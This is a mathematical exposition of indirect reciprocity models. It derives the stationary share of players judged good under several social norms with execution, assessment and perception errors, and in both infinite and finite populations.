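# The share of players judged good under a social norm: its stationary value, assessment error and the resulting level of cooperation

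## The game, the norms and the kinds of error

Indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation among people who rarely meet twice. Someone who helps a stranger earns a good reputation, and third parties who know of it help that person in turn. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, summarized this as "You scratch my back, and someone will scratch yours." Evolutionary game theorists study this with models in which every player is labelled good or bad, and each act of helping or refusing can change the label of the player who acts. The share of good players, g, therefore changes over time until it settles at a stationary value, g*, which depends on how people judge one another and how often they make mistakes. If everyone helps only those they regard as good, g* also determines how much help people give.

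The idea has roots in economics and biology. In a 1986 book on rights and cooperation, Robert Sugden proposed that people lose their good "standing" when they refuse to help someone in good standing, but keep it when they refuse someone in bad standing. In 1992 Michihiro Kandori examined how social norms let a community enforce cooperation when partners change. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated populations in which helping raised a player's "image score" by one point and refusing lowered it by one. Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004), in *How should we define goodness?*, then systematically searched 4,096 combinations of rules for judging and acting, which led to the "leading eight" norms that can keep cooperation stable.

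### One round of the donation game

In each round, two players chosen at random from a large population meet, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor can cooperate, which costs the donor c and gives the recipient a benefit b > c, or defect, which changes neither player's payoff. With b = 3 and c = 1, two players who each give once and receive once both gain 2. However, a donor who considers only the current round does better by defecting, which avoids the cost of 1.

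The population is well mixed (any player is equally likely to meet any other) and so large that the same two players almost never meet again, so the recipient cannot return the favour or take revenge for a refusal. The donor can gain from helping only through reputation, which affects how other people treat the donor. Nowak and Sigmund's first simulations had only 100 players, but with 125 pairings per generation the chance of a repeat encounter was already negligible. Mathematical treatments usually assume an infinite population, in which random fluctuations in g disappear.

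Image scores in those simulations ran from −5 to +5. Nowak and Sigmund reduced the scale to two levels for their analytical model, and most later theory also uses two. After each round, the donor usually receives a new label and the recipient keeps their existing one, so being refused help does not affect a person's reputation. The model in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) has two assessment rules, so the recipient's label can change too.

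### Rules for judging and rules for acting

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) defines a social norm as an assessment rule and an action rule. The assessment rule determines which label a donor gets after an action. The action rule determines whether a donor cooperates, given the reputations involved. *The Logic of Reprobation* (Brandt and Sigmund, 2004) already treated the two separately. The separation matters because a whole population may share one assessment rule while some of its members always help, others never do, and others decide based on the recipient's reputation.

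A donor who considers only the recipient's label can follow one of four action rules: help everyone, help nobody, help only the good, or help only the bad. A player who intends to help the good and refuse the bad is called a discriminator.

A first-order assessment rule uses only the donor's action. A second-order rule also uses the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule adds the donor's own previous reputation. With two actions and two kinds of recipient, a second-order rule assigns one of two verdicts to each of four cases, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) examines all 16. Most of the literature concentrates on four of them, plus a fifth norm under which observers sometimes decline to judge.

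| Norm | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Staying | good | bad | label unchanged | label unchanged |

The norms differ only when the recipient is bad. The last column matters most to discriminators, because they refuse to help bad recipients. Under Scoring and Shunning, a discriminator who does so becomes bad too, and may then go without help until the next chance to help someone good. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, observers excuse the refusal. These two norms differ when a donor helps someone bad, which observers approve of under Simple Standing and disapprove of under Stern Judging.

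Scoring is the two-label version of Nowak and Sigmund's image scoring. Simple Standing applies Sugden's notion of standing to the donation game, and several biologists took it up in the early 2000s. Stern Judging goes back to Kandori's 1992 paper, but Pacheco, Santos and Chalub named it in 2006. Shunning appears in Takahashi and Mashima's 2006 study of observers whose perceptions differ. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai named Staying in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016); earlier simulations by Nakai and Muto had used the same rule under the name "us-TFT". Sasaki and colleagues argued that refusing help to a bad person is hard to judge morally, and that an observer might reasonably abstain from judging it.

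### Execution, assessment and perception errors

An execution error, which has probability e1, happens when a donor means to cooperate but fails. In most of the models discussed here, a donor who means to defect always succeeds. Sasaki and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a lack of resources can stop someone from helping but not from refusing. Other models are symmetric, such as the one in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), where a donor who means to defect may also help by accident.

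An assessment error gives a donor the opposite label to the one the norm prescribes, with probability e2. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, mention wrong observations and false rumours as causes. If e2 = 0.05, each "good" in the table becomes a 0.95 chance of a good label and each "bad" becomes a 0.05 chance. The exception is Staying when the recipient is bad, because the observer then makes no assessment that could be wrong. The difference between the two chances is q = 1 − 2e2, here 0.90. Ohtsuki and colleagues call q the social resolution, meaning the population's ability to tell good from bad. At e2 = 1/2, q is zero and labels are random. Mistaking good for bad need not be as likely as mistaking bad for good, and *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) gives each error its own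 rate.

A perception error occurs one step earlier, when the observer mistakes a refusal for help, or help for a refusal, and then applies the norm correctly to the wrong action. The result is often the same as with an assessment error. Under Scoring and Stern Judging it always is, because the two actions earn opposite labels whether the recipient is good or bad. Under Simple Standing, either action towards a bad recipient earns a good label, so misreading the action does no harm, whereas an assessment error still leaves the donor with a bad label. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) draws the same distinction and adds that, for the leading eight, the two errors play similar roles when nearly everyone is good. Nearly all recipients are then good, so the label depends mainly on what the donor did. Perception errors can also be asymmetric. Glynatsi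 and colleagues analyse the case in which observers mistake defection for cooperation but never the reverse, on the grounds that defectors have a reason to misrepresent what they did.

Execution and assessment errors combine into one number that appears in most of the formulas for g*. Take a donor who intends to help a good recipient. The donor can end up with a good label in two ways:

- The help goes through and observers judge it correctly, with probability (1 − e1)(1 − e2).
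- The help fails and observers misjudge the failure, with probability e1e2.

The sum is the probability that a donor who intends to cooperate gets credit for cooperating:

ε = (1 − e1)(1 − e2) + e1e2

With both error rates at 0.05, the first term is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and the second is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so ε = 0.905. Half of the remaining 0.095 comes from donors who helped but were labelled bad by mistake, and half from donors who failed to help and were labelled bad, as the norm prescribes.

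A donor who intends to refuse a good recipient gets a good label only through an assessment error, with probability 0.05. Intending to help therefore raises the probability of a good label by ε − e2 = 0.855. In general, this advantage equals (1 − e1)(1 − 2e2), so either kind of error reduces it. If donors could also help by accident, a donor who intended to refuse would get a good label with probability 0.095, and the advantage would fall to 0.81. This is one reason to check which execution error each paper assumes before comparing numbers between papers.

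When the recipient is bad, the chance that a donor who means to help is judged good depends on the norm. Under Scoring it is still ε. Under Stern Judging it is 1 − ε, or 0.095, because the donor is judged good only if the help fails or observers misjudge it, but not both. Under Shunning and Simple Standing the donor's action makes no difference, and the chance is e2 under Shunning and 1 − e2 under Simple Standing.

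The literature has no common notation. In *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (2013), ε is the execution error, which is small, whereas here ε is close to one. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay use e2 for assessment errors in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024), but for perception errors in *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*. Nowak and Sigmund use q for the probability of knowing another player's score. Glynatsi and colleagues use h for the share of good players, and so does *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026). Morsky and colleagues also count the orders of norms from zero, so they call Scoring "zeroth order" and Stern Judging "first order". From here on, e1 is the one-sided execution error, e2 the assessment error, ε the combination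 above, q the social resolution and g the share of good players. Scoring counts as first order and Stern Judging as second.

### Public and private assessment

Under public assessment, everyone holds the same opinion of each player. This can happen when one observer sees each interaction and the rest of the population adopts that observer's verdict, mistakes included. Under private assessment, each observer keeps their own opinion of each player and makes mistakes independently. The model then needs an image matrix, a table of what each player thinks of each other player. Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 simulations already included a version of private assessment, in which only a few onlookers updated their view of the donor.

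The same error rate has different effects under public and private assessment. Suppose 100 people form an opinion of a donor and e2 = 0.05. With public assessment, all 100 are wrong together one time in 20 and right the rest of the time. With private assessment, about five of them are wrong each time, even if they all started with the same view of the recipient.

Disagreement also creates a problem that public assessment rules out. A discriminator may refuse to help someone she regards as bad while an observer regards that person as good, so the refusal looks unjustified to the observer. Theorists measure agreement by g2, the probability that two random observers both regard a random player as good. When everyone agrees, g2 equals g. If opinions were independent, each being good with probability g, g2 would be g², so a share of 0.90 would go with an agreement of only 0.81. Real communities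 presumably fall between these two cases, and *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) models some intermediate arrangements, including gossip.

### Two time scales

Labels change with every round. The mix of strategies also changes, because players imitate those who earn more or, in biological versions, are born and die. Theorists nearly always assume that labels change much faster than the mix. For any given mix, they let g settle at g*, calculate payoffs at that value, and then shift the mix a little.

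Morsky and colleagues give two justifications for this assumption: people may have many interactions in a lifetime, and they cannot properly compare strategies until reputations have settled. They also acknowledge that it makes the theory tractable. Nowak and Sigmund's original simulations did not make this assumption. They reset every score to zero at the start of each generation and gave players an average of 2.5 interactions per generation, which left reputations little time to settle. The assumption also requires a single value for reputations to settle at, which Morsky and colleagues proved exists for the five norms in the table.

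## Deriving the stationary share of good players

If everyone is a discriminator, assessment is public and the norm is second-order or simpler, a single linear equation determines the stationary value of the share of good players and how quickly the share approaches that value.

### From one update to a rate equation

In each round, chance picks a donor and a recipient, and the recipient is good with probability g. Let P_G be the probability that the donor ends up with a good label after meeting a good recipient, and P_B the probability after meeting a bad one. Together they summarize everything about the norm and the errors that affects g. The donor's new label is good with probability

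gP_G + (1 − g)P_B

Before the round, the donor was good with probability g. The old label has no influence on the new one, so the expected change in the number of good players is simply the new probability minus the old:

gP_G + (1 − g)P_B − g

In a population of N players, one such update moves the share by only 1/N of this amount. It is convenient to let one unit of time contain N rounds, so that each player donates once per unit on average. In a very large population the random ups and downs cancel, which leaves

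dg/dt = gP_G + (1 − g)P_B − g

For example, suppose both error rates are 0.05 and half the population is good under Stern Judging. Then P_G is 0.905 and P_B is 0.95 (see the table below), so the average donor gets a good label with probability 0.9275. The share of good players therefore rises at a rate of 0.9275 − 0.5 = 0.4275.

The share stops changing when dg/dt = 0. Collecting the terms in g gives

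g* = P_B / (1 − P_G + P_B)

*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) derives a more general formula that reduces to this one when everyone always knows the recipient's label. Glynatsi and colleagues give a simple argument for why there is only one stable value, which also applies here. If errors make P_B positive and P_G less than one, the share of good players rises when nobody is good and falls when everybody is. Since dg/dt is linear in g, it crosses zero exactly once in between.

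The equation also has an explicit solution. With r = 1 − P_G + P_B,

g(t) = g* + (g(0) − g*)e^(−rt)

The gap between the current share and g* thus shrinks at the return rate r = 1 − (P_G − P_B). The difference P_G − P_B measures how strongly a donor's new label depends on the recipient's. If the recipient's label makes no difference, r = 1 and a player's label no longer depends on their past after one donation. If donors nearly always end up with the same label as their recipients, r is close to zero and the share hardly changes.

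In one of Kim and Murase's models, observers see an action only with probability q_o, and otherwise the donor keeps the old label. This multiplies the right-hand side of the rate equation by q_o, so g* stays the same and only the return rate falls. If observers miss half of all actions, the population takes twice as long to reach the same share.

### Why four norms give only two answers

Under all four norms, a discriminator who meets a good recipient is judged good for helping and bad for refusing, so P_G = ε. When the recipient is bad, the discriminator refuses, and the refusal always succeeds because execution errors are one-sided. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, the donor is then judged good unless there is an assessment error, so P_B = 1 − e2. Under Scoring and Shunning, the donor is judged good only if there is an assessment error, so P_B = e2.

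| Norm | P_G | P_B | Stationary share g* | g* at e1 = e2 = 0.05 | Return rate at e1 = e2 = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing, Stern Judging | ε | 1 − e2 | (1 − e2)/(2 − ε − e2) | 0.909 | 1.045 |
| Scoring, Shunning | ε | e2 | e2/(1 − ε + e2) | 0.345 | 0.145 |

These results agree with the formulas that Morsky and colleagues derive for mixed populations when everyone is a discriminator. Their rate equation for Stern Judging contains a misprint, with 1 − ε where discriminators should have 1 − e2. The misprinted equation would put the share of good players at one half, but the equilibrium they report is correct.

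Scoring coincides with Shunning, and Simple Standing with Stern Judging, because discriminators never help a bad recipient. The norms in each pair differ only in how observers judge such help, so they stop coinciding as soon as some players help everyone.

The shares under these norms also diverge if donors can help by accident. Suppose a donor who means to refuse helps instead with probability 0.05. Under Shunning and Simple Standing this changes nothing, because observers judge either action towards a bad recipient in the same way. Under Scoring, observers approve of accidental help, so P_B rises from 0.05 to 0.095 and the share rises from 0.345 to exactly 0.5. Under Stern Judging, they disapprove of accidental help to a bad recipient, and the share falls only from 0.909 to 0.905.

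Under the Staying norm, a donor who meets a bad recipient keeps their old label, so the norm does not fit the table and its rate equation is quadratic.

### How one mistake spreads

Both rows of the table have the same P_G. If everyone were good, donors would get bad labels at a rate of 0.095 per donation under all four norms. Yet the share of bad players settles at 0.091 under Stern Judging and at 0.655 under Scoring.

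The difference comes from what happens after the first mistake. Sasaki and colleagues call a bad image under Scoring "contagious". Suppose that Ann means to help but fails, and gets a bad label. Bob then meets her, refuses to help because she is bad, and becomes bad himself. Carol meets Bob, and so on. A label lasts for one donation on average, and during that time its holder is a recipient about once. Each additional bad label therefore produces P_G − P_B = 0.855 further bad labels on average, and these in turn produce more. The total, including the original one, is

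1 + 0.855 + 0.855² + … = 1/(1 − 0.855) = 1/0.145 ≈ 6.9

Multiplying the rate of original mistakes by this total gives the share of bad players, 0.095 × 6.9 ≈ 0.655. Under Stern Judging the total is 1/1.045 ≈ 0.96, because refusing to help Ann does Bob no harm. Meeting Ann is slightly safer for Bob than meeting someone good, since he can fail when he tries to help but not when he refuses.

Panchanathan and Boyd's *A tale of two defectors* (2003) drew attention to this weakness by showing that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once players make errors, but that a standing strategy can. The paper is about evolutionary stability, which involves more than the share of good players, but the cascade already shows why discriminators fare badly under Scoring even when there are no defectors for them to punish.

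The cascade is also slow. Any gap from g* takes 4.8 donations per player to halve under Scoring, compared with 0.66 donations under Stern Judging. If everyone starts out good, 66% of players are still good under Scoring after five donations each, and 38% after 20, still above the stationary 34.5%. Under Stern Judging, the share is within half a percentage point of its stationary value after three donations each.

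This matters for the assumption that reputations settle before strategies change. In Nowak and Sigmund's first simulations, each player donated only 1.25 times per generation on average. With two labels, errors of 0.05 and everyone good at the start, 89% of players would still be good under Scoring at the end of a generation, so the stationary value of 34.5% would be a poor estimate of the share during that generation.

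Anything that interrupts the chain of refusals raises the share of good players. In another of Kim and Murase's models, the recipient's label is sometimes unknown to both donor and observers. Suppose this happens one time in five, and donors help unknown recipients and receive credit for it as usual. With both error rates at 0.05, their formula gives a share of 0.70 under Scoring instead of 0.345, because donors who meet unknown recipients can recover a good label whatever the recipient did. Under Stern Judging the share stays at about 0.908.

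### Scoring when errors are rare

One might expect that nearly everyone will be good if errors are rare enough. For Simple Standing and Stern Judging this is true. Their stationary share can be written as

g* = (1 − e2) / (1 + e1(1 − 2e2))

which is roughly 1 − e1 − e2 for small errors and tends to one as they vanish.

For Scoring and Shunning, writing out ε gives

g* = e2 / (e1 + 2e2 − 2e1e2)

When both errors are small the last term in the denominator is negligible, and dividing by e2 leaves

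g* ≈ 1 / (2 + e1/e2)

As the two error rates approach zero, the limiting share of good players depends only on their ratio. If the rates are equal, the share tends to one third. It is 0.336 when both rates are 0.01 and 0.334 when both are 0.001. With no execution errors, the share is exactly one half for any positive e2, and with execution errors alone it is zero.

This is because both kinds of error can start a chain of bad labels, but only assessment errors can start a chain of good ones. A donor who refuses a bad recipient is judged good only if an observer makes a mistake. More frequent assessment errors therefore raise the share of good players under Scoring. With e1 fixed at 0.05, increasing e2 from 0.01 to 0.10 raises the share from 0.145 to 0.417. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016), in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, noted the same effect for Shunning, where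 assessment errors add good players by mistake and execution errors add bad ones.

Their baseline shows how much the ratio matters. They set the execution error at 0.08 and the assessment error at 0.01. Without their third kind of error, in which people misremember a recipient's label, the formulas give a share of good players of 0.102 under Scoring and Shunning and 0.918 under the other two norms. A modeller who assumed only assessment errors of 0.01 would find 0.5 under Scoring, even though errors could fairly be called rare in both models.

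Without errors, P_G = 1 and P_B = 0 under Scoring and Shunning, so dg/dt is zero for every g. Every share of good players is then stationary, and the population keeps whatever share it started with. This is why Kim and Murase assume a positive error rate, even though they then let it tend to zero.

The order of the limits therefore matters. The share is 1/(2 + e1/e2) if time goes to infinity before the error rates go to zero, but it stays at its initial value if the error rates go to zero first. Real populations have finite lifetimes and small but positive error rates, so they may be closer to either case. With both error rates at 0.001, Scoring's return rate is about 0.003, and the share takes some 230 donations per player to move halfway to its stationary value. Few modellers of human reputation would assume that many donations, at least if they also want the mix of strategies to change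 in the meantime.

### Mistaking the label or mistaking the action

Perception errors, in which the observer misreads the action, can lead to a different stationary share than assessment errors. We can compare the two by setting e1 = 0 and letting either kind occur with probability e2.

When the recipient is good, the two errors have the same effect, and the donor helps and gets a good label with probability 1 − e2. Under Scoring and Stern Judging, they also have the same effect when the recipient is bad, so the share of good players remains one half under Scoring and 1 − e2 under Stern Judging.

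Shunning condemns both actions towards a bad recipient. With assessment errors, a donor who meets someone bad still has a chance e2 of a good label, which gives a stationary share of one half. With perception errors that chance disappears. P_B is zero, so

g* = 0 / (1 − (1 − e2) + 0) = 0

Good players can now produce good labels only by meeting other good players, and each such meeting fails to do so with probability e2. The share of good players decays to zero at rate e2, halving after about 14 donations per player when e2 = 0.05. Two models of Shunning can therefore have the same norm, strategy and error rate, yet half of all players are good in one and none are in the other.

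Under Simple Standing, perception errors raise P_B from 1 − e2 to one, and the share becomes

g* = 1 / (1 + e2)

instead of 1 − e2. The two values differ by only e2²/(1 + e2). At e2 = 0.05 they are 0.952 and 0.950, a difference that no experiment is likely to detect.

For most norms, it matters little which of the two errors a model assumes, but for Shunning, using a formula derived for one error with the other would be a serious mistake. Shunning also fails completely in *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, where every type of player ends up judged bad even though observers know that errors happen and try to allow for them.

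Scoring's stationary share depends on whether errors favour the donor. If observers' only error is to mistake defection for cooperation, as Glynatsi and colleagues assume, everyone becomes good under Scoring. Donors who help always get a good label, and donors who refuse sometimes do, so the share of good players can only rise. Adding execution errors at the same rate of 0.05 lowers the share to 0.51. When errors are rare, Scoring's stationary share can thus lie anywhere between zero and one, depending on which mistakes people make, whereas Stern Judging's is always close to one.

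### Fluctuations in finite populations

In a population of 50 or 100 people, chance does not cancel out. Santos and colleagues model this with a Markov chain that follows the number of good players, which goes up or down by at most one per round. When everyone is a discriminator and n of N players are good, the probabilities of going up and down (ignoring their third kind of error) are

- up: (N − n)/N × [nP_G + (N − n − 1)P_B]/(N − 1)
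- down: n/N × [(n − 1)(1 − P_G) + (N − n)(1 − P_B)]/(N − 1)

The share of good players rises only when a bad donor is labelled good, and falls only when a good donor is labelled bad. The −1 terms appear because donors cannot be their own recipients.

Morsky and colleagues, whose proofs assume an infinite population, suggest that small populations may fail to converge to a unique equilibrium. In this simple case, the long-run distribution is unique because positive assessment error rates allow the chain to get from any number of good players to any other. The share of good players still fluctuates, by an amount that depends on the norm.

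Under Scoring without execution errors, a donor who meets a good recipient helps and becomes good, while one who meets a bad recipient refuses and becomes bad. The donor therefore copies the recipient's label unless an assessment error reverses it. Equivalently, the donor copies the label with probability 1 − 2e2 and otherwise becomes good or bad with equal probability.

Physicists know this as the noisy voter model, in which people adopt the opinion of a randomly chosen person and occasionally change their minds for no reason. Carro, Toral and San Miguel (2016), in *The noisy voter model on complex networks*, count at least four fields that developed it with little knowledge of each other, including the study of chemical catalysts and of herding in financial markets. Its long-run behaviour is well understood. Kazakevičius and Kononovicius (2025), in *Mean First Passage Time of the Symmetric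 Noisy Voter Model*, give the distribution of the share as a Beta distribution for large N, and as a beta-binomial distribution for finite N. Translated into the terms of Scoring, both shape parameters equal

(N − 1)e2 / (1 − 2e2) ≈ Ne2

so the share of good players approximately follows a Beta(Ne2, Ne2) distribution. Its mean is always one half, in agreement with the formula for g*. Its shape depends on Ne2, which is roughly the number of mistaken labels when each player donates once:

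- If Ne2 is well above one, the distribution has a single peak at one half. With 100 players and e2 = 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.15, so the share usually lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8.
- If Ne2 is about one, the distribution is flat. With 99 players and e2 = 0.01 it is exactly flat, and every number of good players from 0 to 99 is equally likely.
- If Ne2 is well below one, the distribution has peaks at both ends. With 100 players and e2 = 0.001, all the players have the same label about 61% of the time, and they are as likely to be all bad as all good.

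*Consensus and diversity in multi-state noisy voter models* (2019) calls the population size at which the distribution becomes flat the critical size. For Scoring it is 1/e2 − 1, or 19 players at e2 = 0.05. Below that size, the mean of one half is not a typical value. The population switches at random between near-consensus on one opinion and near-consensus on the other, as *Opinion dynamics* (2025) explains for the voter model. A village below the critical size that judged by Scoring would have long periods when nearly everyone was judged good and others when hardly anyone was, without any change in the norm or in how people treat the good and the bad.

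Kazakevičius and Kononovicius derive an equation for the average time the share takes to get from one level to another, which indicates how long these periods last. For the 99 players with e2 = 0.01, it implies that a population with 10% good players needs a little over 200 donations per player to reach 90%. Carro and colleagues point out that the distribution can also be read as the fraction of time the population spends in each state, but that the population must be observed for longer when noise is low. An observer who watched for only 20 or 30 donations per player would probably take the current share for a permanent feature of the community.

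Without errors, a finite population eventually becomes all good or all bad, after which copying changes nothing. The expected share of good players stays constant throughout, so a population that starts with 70% good players has a 70% chance of ending up all good.

Carro and colleagues show that the two-peaked regime persists up to higher noise levels if some people have many more contacts than others. Their model uses the same copying rule as Scoring, but donors only interact with recipients among their own contacts. Collective swings in reputation should therefore occur in larger groups, or at higher error rates, when a few people are involved in most interactions.

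Execution errors skew the distribution of the share of good players. With Santos and colleagues' error rates of 0.08 and 0.01 and 50 players, the mean share under Scoring is 0.102, but about 26% of the time no player is good.

Under Stern Judging, by contrast, P_G and P_B are both 1 − e2 when there are no execution errors, so a donor's new label does not depend on whom the donor met. Each player is good with probability 1 − e2, independently of the others, and the number of good players follows a binomial distribution. With 99 players and e2 = 0.01, the mean is 98 and the standard deviation is about one. Simple Standing gives the same result.

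For large populations, the return rate accounts for the difference between the norms. The variance of the share is then approximately

g*(1 − g*) / (Nr)

Random changes in the share of good players accumulate less under a norm that quickly returns the share to its stationary value. With e1 = 0 and e2 = 0.05, r is 1 under Stern Judging and 0.1 under Scoring. Keeping the standard deviation of the share to one percentage point therefore requires a population of 475 under Stern Judging and 25,000 under Scoring.

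## Norms that also consult the donor's own reputation

Under a third-order norm, observers also consider whether the donor was already labelled good or bad. For example, they may excuse a good donor for refusing to help a bad recipient, but not a bad donor who does the same. A donor's new label then depends on the old one, which makes the rate equation for g quadratic.

### From two pairings to four

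Let P_XY be the probability that a donor with label X ends up good after meeting a recipient with label Y. P_GB, for instance, is the chance that a good donor is still good after meeting someone bad. Donor and recipient are both good with probability g² and both bad with probability (1 − g)², and each of the two unequal pairings has probability g(1 − g). If each player donates once per unit of time, then

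dg/dt = g²P_GG + g(1 − g)(P_GB + P_BG) + (1 − g)²P_BB − g

Setting this to zero and collecting powers of g, Glynatsi and colleagues obtain

c₂g² + c₁g + c₀ = 0

- c₂ = P_GG − P_GB − P_BG + P_BB
- c₁ = P_GB + P_BG − 2P_BB − 1
- c₀ = P_BB

The stationary share is

g* = (−c₁ − √(c₁² − 4c₂c₀)) / (2c₂)

or −c₀/c₁ if c₂ = 0. Under a second-order norm the donor's old label makes no difference, so P_GG = P_BG and P_GB = P_BB. Then c₂ is zero, and −c₀/c₁ is the formula for g* in the previous section.

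If assessment errors can occur in every pairing, the quadratic for dg/dt has exactly one root between 0 and 1. As in the linear case, dg/dt is then positive when nobody is good (it equals P_BB, which is at least e2) and negative when everybody is good (it equals P_GG − 1, which is at most −e2). It must therefore cross zero an odd number of times in between, and a quadratic has at most two roots, so it crosses only once.

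The root g* is stable because the share of good players rises when it is below g* and falls when it is above. Small deviations from g* shrink at the rate √(c₁² − 4c₂c₀), which corresponds to the return rate r of the linear equation.

### How Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched the norms

With two labels and two actions, a third-order assessment rule assigns a label in each of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. An action rule specifies whether to help or refuse for each of the four pairings of donor and recipient labels, so there are 2⁴ = 16 of these. Together they give the 4,096 combinations that Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined in 2004. Some combinations differ only in that "good" and "bad" are swapped, and counting each such pair once leaves 2,080.

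An exhaustive search was feasible because there are only two labels. *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations* (2021) gives a general formula for the approximate number of norms, which comes to about 33 billion for three labels.

For each case, Ohtsuki and Iwasa asked whether a population that followed the norm could resist rare players with a different action rule. They did not need to consider players with a different assessment rule, because labels are public and one dissenter has no influence on them. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* points out that this kind of agreement about labels arises naturally if a central authority makes all the assessments.

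Eight norms combined stability with a high level of cooperation, even with errors in helping and in reporting. In a follow-up paper, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, attributed their success to being nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. Glynatsi and colleagues list four principles that the eight norms share:

- **Maintenance of cooperation:** a good donor should help a good recipient, and stays good by doing so.
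- **Identification of defectors:** a donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad, whatever the donor's old label.
- **Justified punishment:** a good donor should refuse a bad recipient, and stays good.
- **Apology and forgiveness:** a bad donor should help a good recipient, and becomes good by doing so.

These principles settle five of the eight verdicts. The other three concern a good donor who helps someone bad, a bad donor who helps someone bad, and a bad donor who refuses someone bad. Any combination of these three works, which gives 2³ = 8 norms. Under each norm, a bad donor should help a bad recipient if only helping earns a good label, and otherwise refuse and save the cost.

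| Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | Prescribed action when both are bad | g* at e1 = 0, e2 = 0.05 | g* at e1 = e2 = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (Standing) | good | good | bad | help | 0.9500 | 0.9087 |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | bad | good | bad | help | 0.9500 | 0.9087 |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | good | good | good | refuse | 0.9500 | 0.9091 |
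| L4 | good | bad | good | refuse | 0.9500 | 0.9091 |
| L5 | bad | good | good | refuse | 0.9500 | 0.9091 |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | bad | bad | good | refuse | 0.9500 | 0.9091 |
| L7 (Staying) | good | bad | bad | refuse | 0.9475 | 0.9006 |
| L8 (Judging) | bad | bad | bad | refuse | 0.9475 | 0.9006 |

Only L3 and L6 are second-order norms. Scoring and Shunning are missing because they break the principle of justified punishment.

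### What happens when two bad players meet

With no execution errors, donors always do what the norm prescribes. Under L1 to L6, this earns them a good label in all four pairings unless there is an assessment error. The probability of a good label is therefore 0.95 in each pairing, and g* is also 0.95.

Under L7 and L8, a bad donor who meets a bad recipient stays bad whatever they do, so P_BB is only 0.05. The coefficients are c₂ = −0.9, c₁ = 0.8 and c₀ = 0.05, and the equation is

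−0.9g² + 0.8g + 0.05 = 0

Its roots are 0.9475 and −0.059, and only 0.9475 can be a share of players.

The small gap between 0.95 and 0.9475 is easier to understand from the share of bad players, x = 1 − g. Under L7 and L8 its stationary value satisfies

x = e2 + (1 − 2e2)x²

Assessment errors alone make 5% of players bad. Two bad players meet with probability x², here about 0.00275, and in nine out of ten such meetings the donor gets a bad label that they would not have received under L1 to L6. This adds 0.0025 to the share of bad players. The gap is roughly e2² for small error rates, so it falls to 0.0001 at e2 = 0.01. At e2 = 0.2 it would be 0.032, which is no longer negligible.

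Execution errors separate the norms a little further. Under L1 and L2, a bad donor is supposed to help a bad recipient and may fail to do so, while under L3 to L6 the donor refuses, which always succeeds. The failures lower g* by 0.0004 when both error rates are 0.05. The judgment of a good donor who helps a bad recipient never affects g*, because good donors never intend to help bad recipients. Each value in the table therefore applies to at least two norms.

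Differences this small are a poor guide to which norm is most robust. Podder, Righi and Takács (2021), in *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, sorted the eight norms by how they treat two bad players and simulated them on networks, with an unconditional defector appearing about once every ten time steps. L7 and L8, which have the lowest g*, generally withstood scarce information and rapid strategy change best, while L3 to L6 usually failed first. One likely reason is that under L3 to L6 a defector can regain a good label by refusing to help a bad player, without ever helping anyone. g* cannot reflect this weakness because it describes a population in which everyone follows the norm, so there are no such defectors.

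### When everyone can be good

As errors become rare, g* tends to one under all of the leading eight. In general this requires two conditions. Everyone being good must be a stationary state, so dg/dt has to vanish at g = 1, and this state must be stable, so the slope of dg/dt there has to be negative. The value at g = 1 is P_GG − 1, which gives the condition

P_GG = 1

The slope at g = 1 is 2c₂ + c₁ = 2P_GG − P_GB − P_BG − 1. With P_GG = 1, it is negative if

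P_GB + P_BG > 1

So a good donor who meets a good recipient must stay good. The probability that a good donor is judged good after meeting a bad recipient, plus the probability that a bad donor is judged good after meeting a good recipient, must also exceed one.

To see why the sum matters, consider a single bad player in an otherwise good population. Per unit of time, this player donates once on average, always to someone good, and becomes good with probability P_BG. The player also receives once on average, and the donor, who is good, becomes bad with probability 1 − P_GB. The number of bad players therefore falls if P_BG > 1 − P_GB. P_BB does not appear because two bad players almost never meet, so even the harsh judgments of such meetings under L7 and L8 do not prevent an all-good state.

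Under Scoring and Shunning, a bad donor who helps a good recipient always becomes good, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient always becomes bad. The probability that the first donor stays bad is therefore zero and the probability that the second becomes bad is one. Because these sum to exactly one, the number of bad players stays constant on average, which is why the error-free population in the previous section kept its initial share of good players.

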